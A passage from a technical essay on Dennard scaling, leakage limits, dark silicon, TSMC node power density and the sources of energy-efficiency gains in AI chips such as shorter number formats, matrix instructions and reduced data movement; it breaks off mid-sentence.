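The 1974 paper also listed things that do not scale. A wire's resistance rises by a factor of κ as it gets thinner, so signals on long wires do not speed up with the transistors. The current per unit of a wire's cross-section also rises by a factor of κ. Current below the threshold voltage does not scale either, which later stopped supply voltages from falling.

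The group did not follow its own rule strictly. Its preferred 1-micrometre transistor had a 35-nanometre insulator, which was easier to make than the 20-nanometre one in the directly scaled version, and ran at 4 volts instead of 3. It drew about 80 percent as much current, so it used about the same power.

### Shrinking at a constant voltage

Manufacturers can also make transistors smaller without lowering the voltage. They get the same gain in density, but the power behaves very differently.

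In the standard theory for long-channel transistors, current is proportional to the voltage squared divided by the insulator's thickness. If voltage stays constant and the insulator gets thinner, current rises by a factor of κ instead of falling. Capacitance still falls by a factor of κ, so the delay falls by κ² and the clock can run κ² times faster. The energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ. Power density therefore rises by κ² (circuits per unit area) × κ² (clock speed) × 1/κ (energy per switch), which is κ³. Kogge's slides list the same result.

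Real transistors produce somewhat less heat but also gain less speed, because electrons reach a top speed in a strong enough electric field, and extra voltage then hardly makes them any faster. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) assumes that speed rises only by a factor of κ and finds that power density rises by κ². *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) reaches the same figure for Intel's processors. A design that moves to the next generation at the same voltage and a 43 percent faster clock uses the same power on half the area.

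This table compares the three cases for one doubling of density (κ = 1.4).

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by κ | Constant voltage, long-channel theory | Constant voltage, speed rises by κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Energy per unit area per cycle | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power density | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

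With κ = 5, power density stays the same in the first case, rises 125-fold in the second and rises 25-fold in the third, although the gain in transistor density is the same in all three. The claim that Moore's law makes chips hotter therefore holds for a shrink at constant voltage but not for one that follows Dennard's rule.

### The 5-volt years

For roughly the first 15 years after the 1974 paper, the industry mostly did not lower the voltage. According to Critchlow, early chips of this kind ran on 10 to 20 volts. In the early 1970s, manufacturers moved to 5 volts so that their products would work with TTL, a popular family of logic chips. Many transistors could have handled more than 5 volts, so at first the change weakened the electric fields and reduced speed. Manufacturers then kept shrinking the transistors but left the supply at 5 volts, so the fields grew steadily stronger.

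They had several reasons to stay at 5 volts. Customers had invested heavily in 5-volt parts, and connecting 5-volt chips to 3.3-volt ones was awkward. Critchlow adds that, for the same performance, a transistor designed for a higher voltage has a longer channel, so a manufacturing error of a given size matters less and the finished chips vary less in speed. Systems and marketing staff strongly resisted proposals in the mid-1980s to move to 3.3 volts.

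Power rose as the theory predicts. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) describes chips going quickly from one watt to several, and then to more than 10 watts for the last large chips built in NMOS, the technology that preceded CMOS. The industry responded by switching to CMOS circuits instead of lowering the voltage. NMOS circuits drew current all the time, whereas CMOS circuits use almost none unless their output changes. Horowitz and colleagues put the saving at about tenfold for a processor, and the National Research Council gives a factor of more than 30 for a computation. Either saving was large enough to let the industry stay at 5 volts for several more years.

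By the late 1980s, workstation makers wanted faster chips, makers of portable computers wanted chips that used less power, and strong electric fields were damaging transistors. Leading products therefore moved to a supply voltage of 3.3 volts, then 2.5 and 1.8. Borkar says that Intel kept a constant voltage until its 0.8-micrometre generation, while Horowitz and colleagues date the industry-wide change to the 0.5-micrometre generation in the mid-1990s.

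### Power density from 1985 to 2005

Dennard's rule should have kept power density constant once voltages were falling, but the industry followed it only in part. Horowitz and colleagues compared the rule with data on commercial microprocessors. From about 1994 until the 130-nanometre generation, supply voltage roughly tracked feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre. Power density nevertheless rose about 30-fold over the period their data cover, which begins in the mid-1980s.

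Horowitz and colleagues attributed the rise mainly to changes that designers made for speed. The rule assumes that clock speed rises only as much as transistor speed, by a factor of 1.4 per generation, but clock speed doubled. Designers sped up the clock by pipelining, which splits the work of each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less work has to fit into each clock cycle. The National Research Council measured the clock cycle in gate delays, the time one simple logic circuit takes to switch. The cycle shortened from 60–90 gate delays at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 by 2003–2004. Critchlow estimated that clock speeds had risen about 3,000-fold in 25 years, about 100-fold from faster transistors and the remaining 30-fold from better design.

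If the voltage falls by a factor of κ but the clock frequency doubles, power density rises by a factor of about 1.4 per generation instead of staying constant. Intel's power density rose slightly less because its newer designs packed transistors less tightly than the doubling trend. Borkar found that the capacitance per unit area that had to be charged rose 30 to 35 percent per generation, less than the 43 percent that the theory predicts.

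Fast clocks are only part of the explanation, because voltage fell more slowly than Horowitz and colleagues described. *CPU DB* (Danowitz et al., 2012) compiled data on 790 processors and found that voltage fell with roughly the square root of feature size between the half-micrometre and 130-nanometre generations. Dennard, Cai and Kumar found the same trend in IBM's records. Under this trend, halving the feature size lowers the voltage by only about 30 percent. Power density then rises by κ in each generation, even if clock frequency rises only as fast as transistor speed.

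According to figures in Danowitz and colleagues' article, between Intel's 80386, released in 1985, and its Pentium 4, feature size fell 16-fold, voltage fell about 4-fold, and clock speed rose 200-fold. Capacitance per unit area rises as feature size falls, so power density should have risen by a factor of 16 × 200 ÷ 4² = 200. If voltage had fallen 16-fold and clock speed had risen 16-fold, as Dennard scaling requires, power density would have stayed constant. The extra clock speed accounts for a factor of 12.5 (200 ÷ 16), and the smaller drop in voltage accounts for a factor of 16 (16² ÷ 4²), so the two contributed about equally. They also overlap, because a higher voltage makes circuits switch faster and so allows a faster clock.

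Actual power density rose a little more than 32-fold, in line with the earlier figure, although the two estimates are not independent because Horowitz also worked on the database. Danowitz and colleagues attribute the gap between 200 and 32 to design changes such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal to idle parts of the chip.

Over the same period, the energy per switch fell about 256-fold (16 for capacitance and 4² for voltage), whereas the full scaling rule would have cut it 4,096-fold. More complicated processors used up part of this saving. The National Research Council cites a comparison of the Pentium 4 with Intel's older i486 that adjusts for the difference in manufacturing technology. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast but used 23 times the power, or roughly 4 times the energy per instruction.

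In 1999, Borkar extrapolated these trends to 2010. Even if voltage kept falling by 30 percent per generation, the successor to a 100-watt processor from 1999 would use about 2,000 watts. If voltage stayed constant, it could use 10,000 watts. Intel never built such a chip, and the National Research Council's chart of processors up to 2010 shows none above about 130 watts, which the Council gives as the limit for air cooling.

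## Why voltage stopped falling while transistor counts kept rising

Dennard's rule requires the threshold voltage to fall each time transistors shrink, but Dennard and colleagues also found that the way a transistor turns off does not change with its size.

### Leakage and temperature

A transistor below its threshold voltage still conducts a little. An energy barrier separates the source from the drain, and the gate voltage sets its height. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few always have enough to cross. Below the threshold, the current falls tenfold each time the gate voltage drops by

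n × ln 10 × kT/q

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. n is 1 if the gate controls the channel perfectly and larger otherwise. With n = 1 at room temperature, the formula gives 60 millivolts. In the conference talk *Is Dark Silicon Useful?*, computer architect Taylor (2012) treated this as a limit that new materials and transistor shapes cannot remove.

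Transistor size enters the formula only through n, which depends on the ratio of the gate insulator's thickness to the width of the depletion region beneath it. Both shrink by κ, so the ratio stays the same.

Dennard's group noted that dividing the absolute temperature by κ would restore the scaling. For κ = 5, that means running the chip at about 60 kelvin, or −213 °C. They rejected the idea because electrons move much more easily in cold silicon, so the current would no longer have scaled as the theory required. They wrote that anyone designing for room temperature had to accept the limit. Refrigeration also uses energy. Removing one joule of heat at 60 kelvin takes four joules of work, by the ideal-refrigerator formula used in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues, 2003).

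The limit mattered little at first because threshold voltages were high. The group's larger transistor had a threshold of about 2 volts. If leakage changes tenfold for every 80 millivolts, as an example in the article by Horowitz and colleagues implies, that transistor's current when off is 10^25 times smaller than its current at the threshold. With a threshold one-fifth as high, 0.4 volts, it is only 10^5 times smaller. In 2005, Horowitz and colleagues put the best threshold for a fast 90-nanometre circuit at about 0.18 volts. At the same slope, such a transistor passes about 1/200 of its threshold current when off, and a processor of the time had hundreds of millions of them.

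### Lowering the threshold by another 100 millivolts

Suppose a processor runs at 1 volt and uses 100 watts, 77 for switching and 23 for leakage. Horowitz and colleagues cite a result that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 percent of switching power, as it is here. Lowering the threshold and supply voltages by 100 millivolts each would keep the transistors about as fast.

Switching power falls with the square of the supply voltage, so a cut from 1.0 to 0.9 volts lowers it from 77 to 62 watts. If the threshold voltage also drops by 100 millivolts, leakage current rises 46-fold at 60 millivolts per factor of ten. Leakage is less sensitive to threshold voltage in a hot, working chip, and Dennard, Cai and Kumar equated 100 millivolts with a tenfold change at high operating temperature. Even at that rate, ten times the current at 0.9 volts raises leakage power from 23 to 207 watts,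 so the change saves 15 watts of switching power but adds 184 watts of leakage.

So the threshold voltage has to stay roughly where it is, which keeps the supply voltage from falling much, because a transistor's current depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. With the threshold at 0.3 volts, the long-channel formula from the 5-volt era predicts that cutting the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 halves the energy per switch but makes the circuit about half as fast. At 0.5 volts, the energy falls to a quarter and the circuit runs about a sixth as fast. Modern transistors lose less speed than this, but still a lot.

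Horowitz and colleagues calculated the best supply and threshold voltages for a simple 90-nanometre circuit at 80 °C. As the supply fell from 1 volt to 0.7 volts, the best threshold rose only slightly, from 182 to 189 millivolts. At 0.55 volts it rose to 321 millivolts. Dennard's rule would have lowered the threshold along with the supply. Dennard reached the same conclusion a year later with Cai and Kumar, finding that at the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, another cut in both voltages would increase total power for the same performance.

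Differences between transistors raise the minimum practical voltage further, because designers have to set voltages for the leakiest and the slowest chips that a factory produces. Dennard, Cai and Kumar estimated that a chip with no variation in threshold voltage could match the speed of one with a 100-millivolt tolerance while using half the energy per operation. On-chip memory also becomes unreliable at low voltage. The gate insulator had become too thin to shrink further, because electrons tunnel through a layer only a few atoms thick. The industry got around that in 2007 by adopting new insulating materials, but these did not reduce the 60 millivolts of gate voltage needed to cut leakage tenfold at room temperature.

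Supply voltages have fallen a little since then. Horowitz and colleagues described them as falling slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation onwards, and TSMC still offers a version of its 3-nanometre process that saves power by using a lower supply voltage. These cuts are much smaller than the 30 percent per generation that Dennard's rule requires.

### Scaling at a fixed voltage

When the supply voltage stays fixed, as it did in the years when chips ran at 5 volts, only lower capacitance reduces the energy per switch. Power density then depends on the clock frequency the designer chooses.

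| Change per generation | Fixed voltage, fixed clock | Fixed voltage, clock rises by κ |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit area | κ² | κ² |
| Capacitance per circuit | 1/κ | 1/κ |
| Voltage squared | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1 | κ |
| Power density | κ | κ² |
| Power density after one doubling of density | 1.4 | 2 |
| Share of the chip that can be active at constant power | 71% | 50% |
| The same share after four doublings | 25% | 6% |

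The κ³ of the older theory applies to long transistors, which become κ² times faster when they shrink at constant voltage. Short ones gain less speed, partly because electrons have a top speed. Dennard, Cai and Kumar also gave two other reasons. The stronger gate field makes the electrons less mobile, and the resistance and capacitance of the surrounding structure take up more of the delay. The results κ, κ² and κ³ differ only because the clock speeds up by a different amount in each case.

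The table leaves out leakage. Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that if both voltages stay fixed, leakage power per circuit rises by a factor of κ with each shrink, so leakage per unit area rises by κ³, faster than switching power. They concluded that the threshold voltage would have to rise slightly with each generation.

### Dark silicon

A chip with a fixed power limit and rising power density cannot run all its circuits at full speed. Engineers call the part that must be off or slowed at any moment dark silicon. Taylor distinguished dark areas from "dim" ones, which run slowly or in short bursts, and stressed that neither is useless. For example, a processor's on-chip cache is mostly dark when a program needs little data.

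Researchers on GreenDroid, a mobile processor project at the University of California, San Diego, measured the effect in a 2011 article, part of which Butler (2013) reproduced in the lecture slides *Dark Silicon*. They covered 40 square millimetres of chip with copies of a small arithmetic circuit and set a power budget of 3 watts, about what a phone can spare. Within that budget, 5 percent of the chip could run at full speed in TSMC's 90-nanometre process, and 1.8 percent at 45 nanometres. This 2.8-fold fall is somewhat smaller than the fourfold fall predicted in the table for two doublings. The researchers credited the difference to one-off improvements such as strained silicon, which lets electrons move faster. The percentages are so small largely because a phone's power budget is small, and 60 watts would have been enough to run the whole 90-nanometre chip at full speed.

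The best-known forecast is from Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*. They collected data on 152 processors, fitted curves for the least power and area needed at each level of performance, and projected the curves through five more generations under a fixed area and power budget. A third model estimated how fast a set of parallel test programs would run on many possible chip designs. With the industry's own roadmap as input, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. Performance would rise 7.9-fold by 2024, against 32-fold if it doubled with each generation. (They called this "a nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the difference between the two numbers. The ratio is about four.)

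The forecast was right that power would limit processors. Taylor reported in 2012 that the number of cores on real chips was growing about 1.4-fold per generation instead of doubling, and that clock speeds were nearly flat. But the forecast's percentages were not a good guide to later chips, mainly because of three assumptions.

The roadmap projected that clock speeds would rise 3.85-fold between 2010 and 2024, which would have taken a 3-gigahertz desktop processor to nearly 12 gigahertz. Actual speeds rose far less. This assumption strongly affects the projected power density, because at a fixed clock speed the roadmap's voltage and capacitance figures, combined with a halving of circuit area in each generation, keep power density almost constant. The more cautious projection in the same paper, a 1.34-fold rise in clock speed, was closer to what happened. However, it also assumed that voltage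 would fall by only 16 percent, and with its figures power density would rise about sevenfold.

The forecast also assumed a fixed power budget, but manufacturers raised it. The highest-power chip that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues used to fit their curves was rated at 130 watts, while the H100 is rated at 700. Cadence, which makes chip design software, later forecast that 80 percent of a chip would be dark at 5 nanometres, also assuming that the power budget would stay the same as at 28 nanometres.

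The test programs themselves partly limited performance. According to Butler's summary, eight of the twelve could not have kept up with Moore's law even at 500 watts, because they did not contain enough work to run in parallel. Neural networks contain far more parallel work, so the 7.9-fold limit is weak evidence about AI.

### Power density at TSMC's recent nodes

Chipmakers' published figures provide a check on the fixed-voltage table. For each new node, TSMC gives the gain in density and the power that the same circuit uses at the same speed, both relative to an earlier node. Multiplying the density gain by the relative power gives the change in power density at that speed.

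The logic density figures below for N5 and N3E come from TSMC's research summaries and technology pages. The power saving for N3E comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*, the N2 row from its *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*, and the figures for the two newest nodes from its *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). All density gains are for logic except A16's, which is for a whole chip with a mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits.

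| Step | Density gain | Power at equal speed | Power density at equal speed | Speed gain at equal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 30% |
| N7 to N5 | 1.84 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 15% |
| N5 to N3E | 1.6 | 0.66 | 1.06 | 18% |
| N3E to N2 | 1.2 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.84–0.90 | 10–15% |
| N2P to A16 (2027) | 1.07–1.10 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.86–0.94 | 8–10% |
| N2 to A14 (2028) | 1.23 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.86–0.92 | 10–15% |

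Power per circuit has fallen by about 30 percent at most steps, close to the 29 percent that the fixed-voltage theory predicts for a full doubling of density. Rambus, a chip company, quotes a similar estimate from the computer scientist Christian Märtin of a 40 percent gain in energy efficiency per generation after Dennard scaling. But density gains have shrunk from a factor of 1.84 to about 1.2 while the power saving has stayed about the same, so power density now falls from one step to the next. If N2 had doubled logic density with the same power saving, its power density would have risen by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

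At a given speed, the nodes with large density gains raised power density, which is consistent with the claim that Moore's law makes chips hotter. Nodes that have fallen well behind Moore's law have not raised it. Energy use can also now fall without much shrinking. TSMC (2026) announced N2U, a variant of N2 that cuts power by 8 to 10 percent while increasing logic density by only 2 to 3 percent.

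However, few designers of fast chips use the whole improvement to save power. If they keep the power of each circuit the same and run it faster, power per unit area rises in proportion to density. Over the three steps from N7 to N2, logic would become about 3.5 times as dense and 1.5 times as fast, and would give off about 3.5 times as much heat per square millimetre. If N2 logic ran at N7's speed, it would give off only 14 to 22 percent more heat per square millimetre than N7 logic.

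These are a manufacturer's figures for favourable designs. Apple actually got a 1.49-fold density gain from the move to N5. With that gain and TSMC's power saving, power density would be only 4 percent higher at equal speed. Counting whole chips instead of logic alone lowers the N3E figure from 1.06 to 0.86, because memory cells did not shrink.

### Simulations of future nodes

The 12 to 15 percent rise in power density that TechSpot reported comes from imec's simulations of later chips, between the A10 and A5 generations on its roadmap. At constant voltage, the rise makes the chip about 9 °C hotter. This doesn't contradict TSMC's figures. A faster transistor can reach the old speed at a lower voltage, and part of TSMC's advertised saving probably comes from lowering the voltage, whereas imec kept it the same.

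Moving a chip's power wires could heat it more than the extra transistors do. Chips have traditionally carried power and signals in the same metal layers above the transistors. Backside power delivery, which TSMC will introduce with A16, moves the power wires below the transistors, which shortens their path and reduces voltage loss. To make room, manufacturers grind away most of the silicon there, which normally spreads heat sideways from the busiest spots. Imec (2025) estimated that this could raise temperatures by about 14 °C.

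Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Insights of 3-D BS-PDN in Cloud Server SoC Using TCAD Modeling*, followed this up for imec with a simulated 80-core server processor at A10. They combined backside power with a layer of memory stacked on top of the logic, and cooled the chip with a heatsink and forced cooling. It ran about 20 °C hotter than a flat chip with conventional wiring. Putting the logic on top of the memory, closer to the heatsink, reduced the difference to about 15 °C in a case with uneven power use. In a 320-core version with better cooling, this order made the chip about 29 °C cooler than the opposite order. These are simulations of chips that nobody has built, but they indicate that the temperature of future chips will depend on stacking and wiring at least as much as on transistor density.

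### Whether Moore's law needed Dennard scaling

The Shape of Code argues that Dennard scaling was necessary for Moore's law because every transistor gives off heat, so continually adding transistors to a chip will eventually melt it unless each new one gives off less. We can test this argument against the record since the mid-2000s.

Logic density rose 10.6-fold from N16 to N2, multiplying the steps in the table, and all of that gain came after the date the post gives for the end of Dennard scaling. Density also grew without Dennard scaling in the 5-volt years, when the shrink from 2 to 0.5 micrometres made room for about 16 times as many transistors. The claim is therefore false if it means that transistor counts cannot rise unless power density stays constant.

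A weaker version of the claim still holds. A growing transistor count requires some reduction in energy per transistor, or else lower clock speeds, idle circuits or better cooling. Dennard scaling was the most convenient way to meet this requirement, and for a time it also brought higher speed. If the energy per transistor had not fallen at all, a 10.6-fold rise in density would have meant a 10.6-fold rise in power density at equal speed. TSMC's figures imply a rise of only 1.5 to 1.7 times, because the energy per circuit fell by about 85 percent. In the post's fitted curves, the energy of a switch also keeps falling, but more slowly, halving about every 16 months in the earlier period and about every three years later on.

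Mark Bohr of Intel took a similar view in a retrospective on the 1974 paper, which Rambus quotes. He conceded that engineers could no longer follow "the letter of 'Dennard's Law'" but thought its spirit was alive in the search for new transistor designs. That describes the engineering fairly, but the search for new designs does not imply any particular rate of energy saving. Under Dennard's rule, the gain in density was enough to calculate the saving in energy per operation. Since the mid-2000s, density gains of 1.84x and 1.2x have both come with a power saving of about 30 percent, so the transistor count no longer determines the energy.

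### A chip packed with ideal switches

Zhirnov and colleagues asked how dense, fast and low-energy switches could be at the same time if only physics limited them. They modeled a switch as a single electron that can sit on either side of an energy barrier, without assuming that the switch is made of silicon.

The two sides of a switch are distinguishable only if the energy barrier between them is at least kT × ln 2, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. At that barrier height, quantum uncertainty limits the distance between the sides to no less than about 1.5 nanometres and the switching time to no less than about 0.04 trillionths of a second. One square millimetre would hold about 470 billion such switches, roughly 1,500 times the number of transistors in TSMC's densest N2 logic. If they all switched at top speed, the power density would be about 37,000 watts per square millimetre.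 After allowing for electrons that tunnel through the barrier, Zhirnov and colleagues calculated 50,000 to 100,000 watts per square millimetre.

For comparison, they put the surface of the sun at roughly 60 watts per square millimetre. They estimated that convection could remove at most about 10 watts per square millimetre from a silicon surface, and thought that several was a practical limit for a flat chip. *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata and the limits to binary logic* (2006) uses less extreme assumptions, one switch per square nanometre running at 100 gigahertz, and still estimates 1,600 watts per square millimetre.

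Ideal switches would also be useless, because at the minimum energy each one is in the wrong state half the time. A reliable switch needs a higher barrier. In this model, a higher barrier allows smaller and faster switches, so the maximum density, the maximum speed and the energy per switching operation all rise in proportion to the barrier height. The power density of a fully packed chip therefore rises with the cube of the barrier height, so doubling the barrier multiplies power density by eight.

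Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that designers would eventually have to trade density against speed, whatever replaced the silicon transistor. They rejected parallel computing as a way to avoid this trade-off because the extra circuits usually run at full speed too. That conclusion seems too strong for chips that are still far from the limit. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that two units running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy, since slower circuits can use a lower voltage. This works only until the supply voltage gets close to the threshold voltage. Below the threshold, they wrote, circuits run 100 to 1,000 times slower than efficient low-voltage circuits but save only half the energy per operation.

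## Where the energy savings per operation in AI chips came from

Energy per operation in AI chips has fallen at about the pace at which Moore predicted transistor counts would rise. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the energy efficiency of the leading GPUs and TPUs had risen by about 40 percent a year, which doubles it every two years, and its overview *AI energy use*, updated in 2026, gives the same rate.

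Even if the energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled as often as transistor density, smaller transistors don't explain all of the gain. At a fixed voltage, a shrink that doubles density cuts the energy of each switch by about 30 percent, so efficiency would double only every four years from shrinking alone, even if density still doubled every two. By that reckoning, at least half of the efficiency doublings in AI chips came from something other than smaller transistors.

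### How the number format changes the trend

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a slower rate, with energy efficiency doubling every 3.0 years. At that rate, chips become 10 times as efficient over a decade, instead of 32 times.

The two rates differ because they cover different chips and number formats. The 2023 study compared 43 AI chips in 32-bit arithmetic. The 2024 figure covers only the leading chips, which Epoch AI rated in 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia introduced these units in 2017 and has expanded them since, and a 32-bit comparison leaves out most of the gain from them. In the 2023 study, the most efficient chip in 32-bit arithmetic was Nvidia's L40, at about 0.3 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's H100 reaches 1.4 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic.

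The energy efficiency of Nvidia's newer chips has improved less in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI lists the B200, announced in 2024, at 2.2 quadrillion operations per second and Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, at 2.5 quadrillion. Nvidia rates the B200 at 1,000 watts, which gives about 2.2 trillion operations per second per watt, and Blackwell Ultra at up to 1,400 watts, which gives about 1.8 trillion. Growth of 40 percent a year would have raised the H100's 1.4 trillion to almost 4 trillion in three years. Both chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose main change in arithmetic was a 4-bit format.

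In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, Nvidia advertises up to 10 times higher inference throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin, the platform after Blackwell. It also claims that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the H100's generation on one language model, DeepSeek-R1. Rated energy per 16-bit operation fell only about 1.6-fold between the H100 and the B200, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers at most doubles the rated speed. Most of the 50-fold gain must therefore come from faster memory and networking, better software and the choice of test conditions. These are real savings for whoever runs the model, but throughput per megawatt is a poor measure of energy per operation.

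### Fewer bits per number

To multiply two binary numbers, a circuit multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other and adds up the results, as in long multiplication. Two 8-bit numbers require 64 of these small products and two 32-bit numbers require 1,024, so the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the bit width. An addition handles each digit position once, so its energy grows roughly in proportion to the bit width.

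Mark Horowitz of Stanford measured the effect in a 2014 table of energy use per operation for a 45-nanometre process. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reproduced the table in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023).

| Operation at 45 nanometres | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 |
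| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM (separate memory chips) | 640 |

A 32-bit integer multiplication uses 15.5 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, close to the 16 times that the square rule predicts. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers reduces the energy of a multiplication 3.4-fold, a little less than the predicted 4-fold, because part of each number is an exponent, which the circuit adds instead of multiplying.

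Using shorter numbers saves proportionally less energy across a whole chip than in its multipliers. The H100 does 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits, so at the same rated power, halving the length of the numbers halves the energy per operation instead of quartering it. The B200's rated speed also doubles from 8 bits to 4. One reason the savings are smaller is that the energy used to store a number and move it around the chip is proportional to its length, not the square of its length.

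Shorter numbers are less precise, and a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. In a talk published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally explained how Nvidia made such short numbers usable. Most of a neural network's weights, the numbers set during training, are close to zero, with a few far away. Spreading the 16 values over the whole range would leave them too far apart near zero. Nvidia therefore clips the range, treating the few extreme weights as if they were smaller, and packs the values more tightly around zero. According to Dally, the best choice of range makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. Nvidia also gives every 16 numbers their own 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

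### More arithmetic per instruction

A processor has to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. At 45 nanometres this takes a GPU about 30 picojoules, by Dally's estimate, while the multiplication and addition that follow take 1.5. Nvidia reduced this overhead per operation by making each instruction do more work.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Total with overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
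|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 |
| Four multiplies and adds | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 |
| Multiply two 4-by-4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 |

The first three columns are Dally's figures for 16-bit numbers, and the last two are calculated from them. Energy per operation falls 14-fold with no change in the transistors or the width of the numbers. Neural networks suit this approach because nearly all of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

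### Moving data

In Horowitz's table, reading a 32-bit number from DRAM takes 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. Distance is the main reason. Dally gives 5 picojoules for a read from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits and 50 picojoules for a read from a large memory spread across the chip. The large memory is made of the same small blocks, so the other 45 picojoules go into sending the address out and the data back.

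Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy used to move data. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found that the capacitance of on-chip wire stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. They also give more recent energy figures than Horowitz's. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, a fifth of his average for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. Reading DRAM takes about 5 picojoules per bit, a quarter of his figure. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore still uses about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it.

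Designers save energy by fetching each number less often. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each weight once per token for each user. At 5 picojoules per bit, fetching a 4-bit weight takes 20 picojoules, far more than the multiplication. If the server handles 100 users together, it can fetch the weight once and use it 100 times, so the fetch takes only 0.2 picojoules per multiplication. Within the chip, designers order the work so that numbers stay close to where the next step needs them. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic took 47 percent of the energy, and most of the rest went into moving data.

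### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

In 2023, Dally reported that the speed of a single Nvidia chip on AI inference had risen 1,000-fold in ten years, a trend called Huang's law after Jensen Huang. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* questioned whether a law could rest on human ingenuity, which is hard to predict, and the same doubt applies to Moore's law.

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200 and updated the factors.

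| Source of the gain | K20X (2012) to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 |
| Larger instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Process node | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. In Nvidia's version, developers must set the two weights closest to zero in every group of four to zero, then retrain the model so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores only the nonzero weights and their positions.

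The products match Nvidia's rated speeds, which rose from 3.9 trillion operations per second for the K20X to 4,000 trillion for the H100 and 20,000 trillion for the B200. The table covers only speed, and energy efficiency improved less. Dally's 2024 slides give a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency and a 5,000-fold gain in speed, which implies that power per chip rose fourfold. The B200's second die accounts for a factor of two in that increase, because it doubles speed without reducing the energy per operation.

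The rated speeds also assume the shortest numbers and full use of sparsity. A model not prepared for sparsity gets half the speed. In the 32-bit arithmetic that the K20X used, the H100 is only 17 times as fast as the K20X, and about 6 times as fast per watt of rated power.

Nvidia designs chips but leaves the manufacturing to others, so its small factor for the process node is worth checking. Dally said in 2026 that he had judged the node's contribution by performance per watt. TSMC's figures imply a larger contribution. Its steps from 16 to 7 and from 7 to 5 nanometres together cut power at equal speed by a factor of 3.2, and Dally's factor of 2.5 also covers the earlier step from 28 to 16. Finished chips usually gain less than the manufacturer advertises, so the contribution may lie between 2.5 and 6. The total gain of 1,250 is about ten doublings, of which the process node would account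 for only one and a half to two and a half.

Shankar and Reuther, who don't work for a chip company, reached a similar conclusion from 28 accelerators sold by 12 companies. Energy per operation varied more among designs of the same year than new manufacturing technology had improved it over the decade.

Moore's law therefore has a modest direct effect in lowering the energy AI needs, and a less certain indirect one. The circuits that saved the energy, such as matrix units, take up transistors, and Nvidia would have had less room for them without dense chips. Epoch AI lists rising transistor counts, alongside specialised design, among the causes of faster AI chips.

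### Specialised chips on an older process

*Defying Moore*, a study in Communications of the ACM, separated the effect of the process node from the effect of design. It first estimated how much faster an unchanged design would run if it moved from 12 to 3 nanometres on a die of the same size. It divided a program's running time into three parts, one limited by arithmetic, one limited by how fast data arrives from memory, and one spent waiting on individual steps.

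Arithmetic would run 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits would fit and each would be 2.2 times as fast. Memory bandwidth would not change, since it depends little on the node. For a language model, the researchers took the three shares as 64, 26 and 10 percent. If the waiting part speeds up by the square root of the gain in density, which is 2.6, the whole program speeds up by

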